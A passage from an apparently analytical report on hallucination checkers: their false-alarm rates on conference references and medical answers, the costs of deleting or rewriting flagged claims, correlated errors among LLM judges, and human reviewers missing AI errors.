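Neither conference has published how many flags its reviewers dismissed, so the public can't tell how much of the reviewers' work went to false alarms.

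### An illustrative estimate of the work

HALLMARK's error rates allow a rough, illustrative estimate of the work for a conference the size of ICLR. ICLR's actual workload would differ because it used a different checker. Suppose each of the 19,525 papers has 50 references, 2 percent of references are fake, and a person needs five minutes to check a flag. That gives 976,250 references, of which 19,525 are fake and 956,725 are real.

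Sonnet 4.6 would correctly flag about 17,900 fake references (0.916 × 19,525) and wrongly flag about 154,000 real ones (0.161 × 956,725). Checking all 172,000 flags would take 14,300 hours. The table compares these figures with those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cascade, and also shows the results with a tenth as many fakes.

| Checker | Base rate | Flags | Correct flags | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
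| Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 172,000 | 17,900 | 14,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 57,000 | 9,300 | 4,800 |
| Cascade | 2% | 55,000 | 19,300 | 4,600 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 159,000 | 1,800 | 13,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 50,000 | 900 | 4,100 |
| Cascade | 0.2% | 38,000 | 1,900 | 3,200 |

Without a checker, people would need about 81,000 hours to look up every reference. All three checkers save most of that work. Gemini and the cascade create about the same amount of work, but the cascade finds twice as many fake references.

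If ICLR had divided the flags at a 2 percent base rate among its 18,054 reviewers, each would have spent about 48 minutes checking Sonnet 4.6's flags, or 15 minutes checking the cascade's, which seems manageable. If three people each spent five minutes on every flag, the total would be 43,000 hours for Sonnet 4.6 and 13,700 for the cascade. A handful of program chairs could hardly have checked the cascade's 55,000 flags, so the system ICLR actually used probably raised far fewer.

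Two of the assumptions are reasonably safe or easy to adjust. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) counted an average of 42 references per paper at recent language-technology conferences, and using that figure would reduce the hours by about a sixth. The time per flag is much less certain. In *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people took about a month to verify 2,530 flags, which is about an hour per flag if they worked on it full-time.

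In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn report sorting through 172 flags "in a matter of minutes". Their program, Hallucinator, puts a ready-made Google Scholar search next to each flag, so the reviewer can quickly see whether the paper exists. At 30 seconds a flag, Sonnet 4.6's 172,000 flags would take about 1,430 hours. A good interface may therefore save more work than a better checker.

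The 2 percent base rate, which implies an average of one fake reference per submission, is almost certainly too high. ICLR rejected only 779 papers, or 4 percent, for all procedural and content violations combined. If all the fakes were in those papers, each would contain about 25. Russinovich and colleagues found that usually fewer than 1 percent of references were fake in papers accepted at four leading conferences. The rate may be higher in submissions, but probably not as high as 2 percent.

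If the base rate of fakes were a tenth as high, reviewers would have only 8 percent less work checking Sonnet 4.6's flags, because nearly all of those flags were false to begin with. Only one in 89 of its flags would then be right, compared with about one in 20 of the cascade's.

### False alarms in real audits

Actual audits test whether these calculations are too pessimistic. They differ widely, as the table shows.

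| References checked | Flags people reviewed | Confirmed fakes | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million, in AI and security papers | 2,530 | 739 | 29% |
| 9,012, in 50 surveys of language models | 326 | 13 | 4% |
| 2,649, in 50 papers already known to contain fakes | 172 | 107 | 62% |

Xu and colleagues did the audit in the first row. Their program wrongly flagged fewer than one real reference in 1,000, a far lower rate than any in HALLMARK. The program tries several databases, then a web search, then rereads the reference in case it made a mistake the first time. It also compares only titles, so it would pass a real title with invented authors. A conference that copied this design would give its reviewers much less work but would miss some of the fakes in HALLMARK.

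The last row comes from Stringhini and Blackburn's test of Hallucinator. The tool's precision was high largely because the test used only papers in which GPTZero had already found fakes. Hallucinator wrongly flagged about 2.6 percent of the real references and caught 71 of the 74 fakes from GPTZero's list that were still in the papers. If fakes were much rarer, as in the language-model surveys, the same rates would mean that only about 5 percent of its flags were right.

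The 65 false alarms had three causes. In 32 cases, the program misread the PDF, for example by taking an author's name as part of the title. In 23, the cited authors didn't match the database record, often because the record listed no authors or named people where the paper named a company. The other ten works were real but missing from every source the program searched. Better software could remove most of these errors, but a person would still have to judge the works that no database lists.

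The 50 surveys in the middle row show what can happen if nobody reviews the flags. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17 percent of their references could not be traced, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter withdrew the finding that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear, and had copied extra text onto the end of valid DOIs. It labelled 939 references as phantoms, none of which turned out to be fabricated. It also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, including three that contained fabricated references.

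For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and sent 326 doubtful ones for individual judgment. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped prepare the verdicts, and İlter reviewed them. Thirteen references were fabricated, or 0.14 percent of all the references checked. Before this review, the program's list of suspect references would have included only five of the thirteen.

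A checker that raises few false alarms on a test set can still raise many on real papers. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes tests comparing GPT-5.2 with CiteAudit, a checker that combines several AI agents. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the laboratory test, but 1,380 of 2,889 references (48 percent) from real papers. CiteAudit wrongly flagged 4.7 percent in the laboratory and 3.5 percent in real papers, though its own developers ran the comparison.

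High precision is possible even when fakes are rare. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports an audit of 97.1 million references that found 4,046 fakes, or one in 24,000. The automated system had 91 percent precision. If that rate applies to the 4,046 references it identified as fake, the system raised only about four false alarms per million references checked. But Kim and colleagues note that the auditors did not measure how many fakes the system missed. A checker can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious fakes.

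### Choosing a threshold

Most checkers give each reference a score, and whoever runs them sets the threshold above which a reference is flagged. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much time reviewers have and how much harm missed errors and false alarms each do.

Time is often the tighter limit. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey of people who review scientific papers, in which 178 of 203 named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. At five minutes a flag, a conference with 1,000 hours for the work can check 12,000 flags, about a fifth of the cascade's flags in the 2 percent example. It must then raise the threshold or check the most suspicious flags first.

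A simple way to rank papers is by the number of flags in each, because a PDF error usually produces one, while a list pasted from a chatbot may produce several. Sakai and colleagues checked by hand all 2,950 papers they had flagged, so their results show how much a conference would have found if it had stopped checking earlier.

| Papers reviewed | Number of papers | Papers with a confirmed fake | Share confirmed |
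|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more flags | 77 | 59 | 77% |
| Three or more | 168 | 96 | 57% |
| Two or more | 694 | 172 | 25% |
| All flagged papers | 2,950 | 295 | 10% |

Reviewing only papers with at least two flags would have found 58 percent of the affected papers with 24 percent of the work. Among the remaining papers, reviewers had to open 18 to find each additional one with a fake reference. But stopping early will almost always miss an author who invents a single reference.

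A conference with more time can weigh missed fakes against false alarms. If 2 percent of references are fake, Sonnet 4.6 catches about nine more fakes per 1,000 references than Gemini 2.5 Pro but raises 109 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a fake is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If 0.2 percent are fake, missing one would have to be about 126 times as bad.

A false alarm wastes a few minutes if a person checks every flag, but an honest author can lose a publication if a program rejects papers automatically. A conference therefore needs a much higher threshold for rejecting a paper than for asking a person to look at it.

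Suppose a reference has probability *p* of being fake, missing a fake is as bad as wasting *M* minutes of someone's time, and a review takes *k* minutes. The review is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than *k*. If missing a fake is as bad as wasting an hour, a five-minute review makes sense whenever *p* is above 1/12, or 8 percent. If rejecting an honest author's paper is ten times as bad as missing a fake, rejection makes sense only when *p* is above 10/11, or 91 percent. In the 2 percent example, an average flag from Sonnet 4.6 or the cascade justifies a review but falls far short of justifying a rejection.

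Researchers disagree about how to treat papers with confirmed fake references. Stringhini and Blackburn, who have both chaired conferences, regard fake references as misconduct and argue that conferences must reject papers that contain them. Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties, because an author may have copied the error from Google Scholar or a reference manager. A reviewer can establish in minutes that a cited paper doesn't exist, but that check doesn't show how the reference got into the bibliography.

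Having authors run the checker before they submit can reduce both the work and the risk of a false accusation. In the 2 percent example, an average author would have about nine flags to check with Sonnet 4.6, or three with the cascade. Authors can clear most of these quickly because they should already have the cited papers. Kim and colleagues recommend a checker with a high detection rate for this use, and one with few false alarms when a conference has to review the flags itself.

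A chatbot usually has no reviewer to dismiss false alarms. At a base rate of 1.3 percent, a guardrail that deleted every claim the example checker flagged would remove about 12 true claims for each hallucination. The company would save the cost of human review, but its users would lose correct information with no way of knowing it. A guardrail that deletes text therefore needs a much higher threshold than one that only adds a warning or a link to the source.

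## How much error the defences remove

A guardrail that deletes or rewrites flagged text changes what readers see before anyone reviews the flags. Its benchmark score measures how well it separates supported claims from unsupported ones. The benefit to readers also depends on how common errors were in the original text, how much correct text the guardrail removes with them, and whether rewriting adds new errors.

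### The best benchmark scores

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark for grounded checking. It combines 11 datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, and its test set contains 29,320 claims. The leaderboard averages the balanced accuracy scores from the 11 datasets, so the smallest, with 358 claims, counts as much as the largest, with 16,371.

Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max had the best published average in mid-November 2026, at 79.45 percent. Hobbs and Hinson measured 79.51 percent for GauntletScore, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 78.5 to 80.5, so the two are effectively tied. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The five best published systems are within one point of each other, too close for a buyer to choose between them on this average.

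Hobbs and Hinson were testing their own product, but they froze the system before the test, ran every claim once and published the verdicts. They could not change the fact that the benchmark's labels are public. Any model on the leaderboard may have seen the labels in training, and if it had, it would probably do worse on new text.

Scores also vary widely with the kind of text. GauntletScore and the leading published systems all score about 60 percent on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions that specialists compiled. AggreFact-CNN pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, and a typical error is one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in that set, while its Reader A alone caught 21. GauntletScore's 76.5 percent was still the best result on the leaderboard for this dataset, but the confidence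 interval runs from 69.8 to 83.0 because the set contains so few errors.

### What deletion would do to a text

The simplest use of a checker is to delete every claim it flags. If *r* is the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, deletion changes the odds that a claim is unsupported as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*).

Across the 11 datasets, GauntletScore catches an average of 77.2 percent of unsupported claims and keeps 81.9 percent of supported ones. It therefore multiplies the ratio of unsupported to supported claims by 0.228/0.819, or 0.28. Reader A catches 66.6 percent and keeps 89.1 percent, which gives a multiplier of 0.37. The table applies these rates, and GauntletScore's rates on three of the datasets, to a text with 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported.

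| Checker and kind of text | Errors left | Sound claims lost | Error share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, average | 23 | 163 | 3.0% |
| Reader A alone, average | 33 | 98 | 4.0% |
| GauntletScore, RAGTruth (answers based on documents) | 9 | 136 | 1.2% |
| GauntletScore, AggreFact-CNN | 42 | 45 | 4.7% |
| GauntletScore, ExpertQA | 41 | 356 | 6.9% |

Deletion cuts the error share from 10 percent to 3 or 4 percent on average. GauntletScore removes about 11 more errors than Reader A, but it also removes 65 more sound claims, or about six for each extra error. Deletion would be hard to justify for specialist answers like those in ExpertQA, where it removes 40 percent of the sound content and still leaves 7 percent of the remaining claims unsupported.

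Like the checker in the earlier example, GauntletScore deletes more sound claims per error removed when errors are rare. At a base rate of 1.3 percent, it would delete about 18 sound claims for every error it removed.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

A system can also try to repair a flagged claim. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared deletion with two gentler methods. They used answers from RAGTruth, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector judged 916 of 2,700 answers faulty, and a program split these into 7,926 claims. A language model then compared each claim with the source and flagged 3,014.

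The first version of the system deleted every flagged claim. The second substituted a passage from the source, or deleted the claim if none was suitable. The third had a small language model rewrite the claim, and fell back on substitution or deletion if the new wording failed a check.

One answer gave the date of a woman's arrest and said she could face 15 years in prison, but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deletion removed both claims, while the rewrite kept the supported one. Substitution sometimes went badly wrong, as when it replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a complaint about the menu.

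Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination.

| Version | Text kept | Faulty, according to Qwen | According to Llama | According to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Deletion | 64% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Substitution | 75% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewriting | 80% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, judging more answers faulty when a method kept more text. But their percentages are not believable, because Qwen accepted only 26 percent, and Gemma only 2 percent, of the 176 original answers in which people had found no hallucination. A company that used Gemma to evaluate its guardrail would conclude that the guardrail did almost nothing.

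The human labels allow a better estimate of the effect of deleting claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues matched 6,921 of the claims to the passages people had marked, and 1,206 (17.4 percent) were unsupported. The next table, calculated from their counts, shows the results of deleting every claim whose probability of support is below a given threshold, for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Errors left | Error share afterwards | Sound claims lost |
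|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 254 | 5.2% | 1,098 (19%) |
| 0.50 (used in the study) | 171 | 3.9% | 1,549 (27%) |
| 0.90 | 108 | 3.0% | 2,217 (39%) |

Most of the benefit comes at the lowest threshold. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.90 removes another 146 errors and 1,119 sound claims, or nearly eight sound claims for each error. The actual loss of sound claims is somewhat larger than these figures show, because a claim counts as unsupported if any part of it overlaps a marked passage, as with the arrest date and the prison sentence.

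The system also changed 84 percent of the 176 answers that people considered clean. Deletion shortened these answers by about a quarter on average, compared with 10 percent for rewriting.

The system tries to repair only the answers that its detector flags. The detector missed 203 of the 943 answers in which people had marked a hallucination, so even perfect repair would have left 7.5 percent of all 2,700 answers faulty, compared with 35 percent before repair.

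Nobody measured whether readers found the repaired answers more useful. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that tests of revision report both how many claims gained support and how much of the original answer's supported content remained. Chen and colleagues make a similar recommendation for conformal filtering.

### Correcting answers about heart disease

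Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, followed errors through a complete system and had people review the checker's results. They wrote 160 questions about four sets of guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Most describe a patient and ask how the guidelines apply. A practising internist reviewed all 160.

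GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared each with five passages retrieved from the guidelines. If GPT-4.1-mini found a contradiction, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer and the check began again, up to three times. The team tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

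The checker flagged 606 claims on its first pass, and the team examined all of them. Only 284, or 47 percent, were hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the checker was wrong to flag them. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to another source and 37 followed a different edition of the guidelines.

After the corrections, the checker still flagged real errors in 32 of the 1,920 answers, or 1.7 percent. Masimov and colleagues compare this with the initial 284 hallucinations and conclude that the system reduced hallucination roughly tenfold.

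Both numbers cover only errors the checker flagged, so that conclusion is too generous. To estimate how many errors it missed, the internist reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict, and found that five were wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the 100, the team estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. Because the sample was so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 95 to 963.

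The table adds these missed errors to both sides of the comparison, on the assumption that they survived into the final answers. Its figures are for individual errors, and the 32 faulty answers contained 49 errors.

| Errors the checker missed | Errors before correction | Errors after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (low estimate) | 379 | 144 | 62% |
| 452 (central estimate) | 736 | 501 | 32% |
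| 963 (high estimate) | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

The system removed about a third of the errors on the central estimate, far short of nine tenths. Even that estimate may be too high, because it leaves out any error that a rewrite introduced and the checker then accepted.

Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 errors still flagged at the end. The audit grouped repeated claims together and found 75 distinct sound claims that the checker had wrongly flagged. GPT-5.4 turned 15 of these into errors because it had been instructed to fix claims that needed no correction. It did better with real errors, fixing 38 of 59 cleanly and weakening another eight into claims that were easier to defend.

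The errors that got past the checker were small and plausible. Two answers gave a threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another raised a recommendation from Class IIa to Class I, the strongest grade. A doctor reading quickly would be unlikely to notice either error.

Repeating the whole process found more errors. A single run flagged 36 to 41 percent of the 59 distinct hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71 to 80 percent. But each run started from its own answer, so some of the errors it failed to flag may not have been in its text. A run cost less than two cents per answer, so a hospital could afford three, but it would also have to deal with the extra false alarms.

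The study probably overstates how often a well-designed medical product would make such errors, because GPT-5.4 wrote its first answers without seeing the guidelines. The study also relied on a single internist. The main lesson for other tests is that a system's own checker cannot measure the system's success.

### Other tests of the whole system

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses a checker that contains no language model to compare statements in 104 generated hospital discharge summaries with the patients' records. The checker applies fixed rules to matching statements. For instance, it flags a creatinine level of 1.2 if the record has 2.1, or a fever described as ending before discharge if the record shows it continuing.

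The researchers measured detection without altering the summaries, but the effect of deletion can be calculated from their counts. Of 3,786 statements, 944 were unsupported, and the program caught 656 of those. Deleting everything it flagged would reduce the unsupported share from 25 percent to 11 percent, but would also remove 502 of the 2,842 sound statements (18 percent).

Zeba and colleagues emphasise that their program's 79.1 percent accuracy is higher than that of earlier systems, but a program that approved every statement would have scored 75.1 percent, because that share of the statements was sound. The starting error rate is also puzzling, because it implies about nine unsupported statements per summary, yet two clinicians gave 97 of the 104 summaries at least four out of five for factual accuracy. The labels may count many departures from the record that a clinician would consider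 trivial.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The system first tries to answer from memory. If a confidence check fails, it searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web. It writes a new answer from what it finds, checks the claims, and apologises if it can't support them.

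A larger model acting as judge preferred this system's answer to Llama's unaided one on 50 percent of general questions and 83.7 percent of questions about who held a position at a particular time. The second figure excludes 64 of the 150 questions, which failed when the search service reached its quota. The judge might also have preferred some answers because they were more direct rather than more accurate. Haque and colleagues didn't measure how many of the unaided model's claims were unsupported, so the reduction is unknown. In the system's answers, 14 to 33 percent of claims lacked support in the retrieved documents, depending on the type of question. The highest figure partly reflects short numerical answers, where a difference in units or year can count as an error.

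Good evidence doesn't help if the question contains the mistake. When the system was asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, it found reports of his 2022 victory and wrongly confirmed a second win. A checker that compares claims with documents can approve much of this answer, because the documents do describe Messi winning a World Cup.

Chen and colleagues found that conformal filtering's guarantee broke down in some tests. When they calibrated a filter on 50 labelled examples written by GPT-4 and used it on text from other models, the share of error-free answers fell furthest below the target on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced up to half of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers fell sharply as the proportion of false claims rose.

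Including enough false claims in the calibration set restored the promised share, but the filter then returned far more empty answers, because the threshold needed to exclude convincing errors also excluded most other claims. Scoring the claims with a bigger model did not reliably help. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers as well as one with 32 billion.

### What web search leaves uncorrected

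Giving the model a search engine is meant to prevent errors before they reach a checker. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on difficult questions about law, medical guidelines, scientific research and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked them for the claimed information.

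For the three subjects other than programming, the table shows the share of sampled claims that failed this test. For programming, it shows the share of whole answers that used a nonexistent package, function or installation command.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
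| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, but in two of the eight comparisons it made no difference or made results slightly worse. The legal results are disappointing because law depends heavily on sources a model can look up. Most of the legal questions came from an earlier study of commercial legal research tools, but Fan and colleagues tested general-purpose models, so the results don't show how well the specialised tools work.

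Most of the remaining errors were claims that misdescribed a source or went beyond it. On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a false reference from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and the share with content the source didn't support from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. GPT-5.2 Thinking improved about as much on references, but 51.6 percent of its claims still had unsupported content. The models often couldn't open the PDF of a paper they had found, so they may have filled in its details from an abstract or from memory. A reference checker such as RefChecker would pass nearly all of these unsupported claims.

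Long conversations add to the problem because a model can treat its own earlier mistakes as evidence. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later.

These rates are much higher than most users would encounter, because Fan and colleagues chose obscure subjects on purpose and counted a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination. Their judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9 percent of decisions about content, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. The models date from late 2025, and current ones may do better. The comparison with and without search is more informative than the rates, since the test was the same for both versions.

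Checkers that do their own searching have similar difficulties. Wang and colleagues tested five such systems using GPT-4o and reported F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision and reach 1 only if both are perfect. On false claims, their own system scored between 0.62 and 0.76 on three benchmarks, and SAFE scored between 0.53 and 0.68. A checker with an F1 score of 0.62 might, for example, catch 62 percent of false claims and be right about 62 percent of the claims it flags. Newer models would probably improve on these scores.

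### Why adding layers helps less than expected

Search and GauntletScore together would probably remove fewer errors than their separate results suggest. With search, 30.2 percent of Opus 4.5's claims in HalluHard were still faulty. If GauntletScore then flagged claims at its average benchmark rates, deleting them would reduce the share to about 11 percent. But the errors left after search are probably harder to catch than those in the benchmark, because search has already removed most of the invented references and left plausible misreadings of real sources.

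The same difficulty arises with two checkers. Suppose each misses a share *m* of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 30 percent of errors, the share that both miss depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. Both miss 9 percent when ρ is 0, about 20 percent when it is 0.5, and 30 percent when it is 1. When ρ is 1, the second checker adds cost but catches no errors that the first missed.

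Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions and make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

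Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, so choosing a checker from a different company should help a little. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If that trend has continued since 2025, checks by a second model may be becoming less independent as models improve.

The team also used individual models to judge the others' answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. The questions came without documents, so the finding applies most directly to a checker that relies on memory. A source document can correct a shared error if the checker reads it properly.

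The cardiology study shows that checkers share errors even when they have documents to check against. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat many of GPT-4.1-mini's checks using the same retrieved passages. If the two models made mistakes independently, GPT-5.4 would flag hallucinations at the same rate whether or not GPT-4.1-mini had caught them. The table shows that the two rates differ widely. Its figures weight the internist's sample to represent all 300 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 reviewed.

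| Claim and first checker's verdict | Share the second checker flagged |
|---|---|
| Hallucination, flagged | 82% |
| Hallucination, accepted | about 32% |
| Sound claim, flagged | 48% |
| Sound claim, accepted | about 3% |

The second row is based on only five errors, so the true figure could be very different. Masimov and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 flagged three of the five and suggest that a second checker could stop most of the remaining errors. But the internist read every accepted claim that GPT-5.4 disputed and fewer than a third of the others, so the review probably missed some errors that GPT-5.4 had also missed. With an estimate of those included, GPT-5.4 probably caught about three errors out of nine or ten.

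The evidence on false alarms is firmer because it covers hundreds of claims. GPT-5.4 also flagged almost half of the sound claims that the first checker had wrongly flagged, but it rarely flagged sound claims that the first checker had accepted. Requiring both checkers to agree before flagging a claim would therefore remove only about half of the false alarms in this system. One likely reason for the overlap is that both models read the same passages, so a misleading passage can cause both to make the same mistake.

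GauntletScore's results are similar. On the sample of 2,992 claims, its three readers working alone had balanced accuracies of 78.7, 77.8 and 79.6 percent. If their errors were independent, a simple majority vote would reach about 88 percent. The full system, which uses more elaborate rules than a vote, reached 80.0 percent. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes in the human labels, which make every reader look wrong at once, and more checking of the claims could not recover that part.

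Larger panels have the same limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between them. With nine judges, an average correlation of 0.44 gives about two effective votes.

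Mixing different types of language model doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well decision models and general-purpose models grade work against written criteria. The general-purpose models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a decision model, so cascades gained little. Unclear criteria and disagreements between human graders may explain part of this overlap. The evidence is more encouraging for fact-checking itself, where Do Rosario and Atef found that Jev and GPT-6 Astra made different errors.

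A second layer is more likely to help if it uses different evidence from the first. A legal database has no record of a fictitious case, even if several language models rate the citation as plausible. A rule that compares numbers would flag 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170, if the system had retrieved the right passage. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a checker for numbers and recommendation grades would have caught four of the five errors that the internist found.

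Disagreement between similar models can still help people choose which claims to check. In the cardiology study, 27 percent of the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 percent of the other accepted claims. A doctor who read only the 11 disputed claims out of 300 would have found three errors, but would probably have missed another six or seven among the 289 that both models accepted.

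## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A doctor who reads the 11 disputed claims in the cardiology study helps patients only by recognising the three that are wrong. Every safeguard that ends with human review depends on the reviewer recognising errors, and people whose job is to catch errors often miss them.

### Errors that got past reviewers

NeurIPS assigns at least three reviewers to each paper. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that the conference also told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations. The GPTZero audit covered 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 fake references in 53 papers, 1.1 percent of those scanned.

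GPTZero sells the program it used, but an employee checked every flag by hand, and some of the fakes are hard to dispute. One lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and three give a preprint number that ends in "XXXX". One paper contains 13 of the 100. The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, because the author may have asked a model only to format a citation. In one case, the researchers supplied the real work they had meant to cite.

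Russinovich and colleagues counted a reference as fake only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong. They ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names. Even with this narrow definition, they found that about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, had at least two likely fakes. Some award-winning papers also contained likely fakes.

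One in twenty would be about 260 NeurIPS papers, five times as many as GPTZero lists. GPTZero's count may be lower partly because it published only fakes that a person had confirmed, and it says it found hundreds more. But İlter's withdrawn finding shows how far a program can overcount, so GPTZero's 1.1 percent is the safer minimum.

A quick search would not reveal some of these errors. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference with a real paper's title and conference but four wrong authors and a page number on which no paper begins. A reviewer who searched for the title would find it and might not check the other details. The same audit confirmed three fake references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

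Authors should catch these errors before any reviewer sees them, but many don't check for them. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a survey by Xu and colleagues in which 41.5 percent of 97 researchers said they copied and pasted bibliography entries without checking them.

Court records show a different mix of missed and caught errors. Hobbs and Hinson's figure of 2,292 cases comes from Damien Charlotin's database, which includes a case only after someone has noticed the suspect material. Each entry therefore records that one person filed the text and someone else, such as an opponent or a judge, caught it. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track all fake citations. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026, so it grew by more than half in six months. Some of the additions may be older cases, which would fit Charlotin's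 view that new ones became less common during the year.

*The Future of Truth*, a book about AI by Steven Rosenbaum, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet still contained 26 quotations that failed later scrutiny. A *New York Times* reporter called five days after publication to ask for the source of one of them. Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that he and his editors caught the obvious hallucinations, such as dead links and quotations without a source, but missed some errors that "read cleanly".

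He also says that AI tools "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been accurate in the first round and wrong by the fifth. A check covers only the version checked, so an author who uses AI to polish a text has to compare the quotations with their sources again afterwards.

All these cases show that false text gets through, but they don't show how good the reviewers were, because a detection rate requires the number of errors caught as well as the number missed. If NeurIPS reviewers rejected another 53 papers because of fake references, they caught half of the affected papers, and if they rejected 1,000, they caught 95 percent. GPTZero looked only at accepted papers, so its audit doesn't show which figure is closer. It also doesn't show whether reviewers looked up the references and missed the fakes or never looked them up.

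Scanning all 21,575 submissions before review would supply most of the missing information. The scan would cost less than $900 at RefChecker's price of four cents a paper, though people would also have to confirm the flags. There is no equally cheap way to find out how many errors Rosenbaum's editors removed or how many court filings contain AI-written text.

### Experiments with planted errors

An experimenter who plants the errors knows how many there are, and can calculate the share that reviewers catch.

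Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

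For each of the four errors, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed it, and between seven and nine sent the faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four, yet 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

Doctors may be more selective in their real work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4 percent of the drafts their system offered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials nearly always edited drafts before sending them. But an edit doesn't prove that the clinician checked the facts, since someone can easily shorten a reply and leave the error in.

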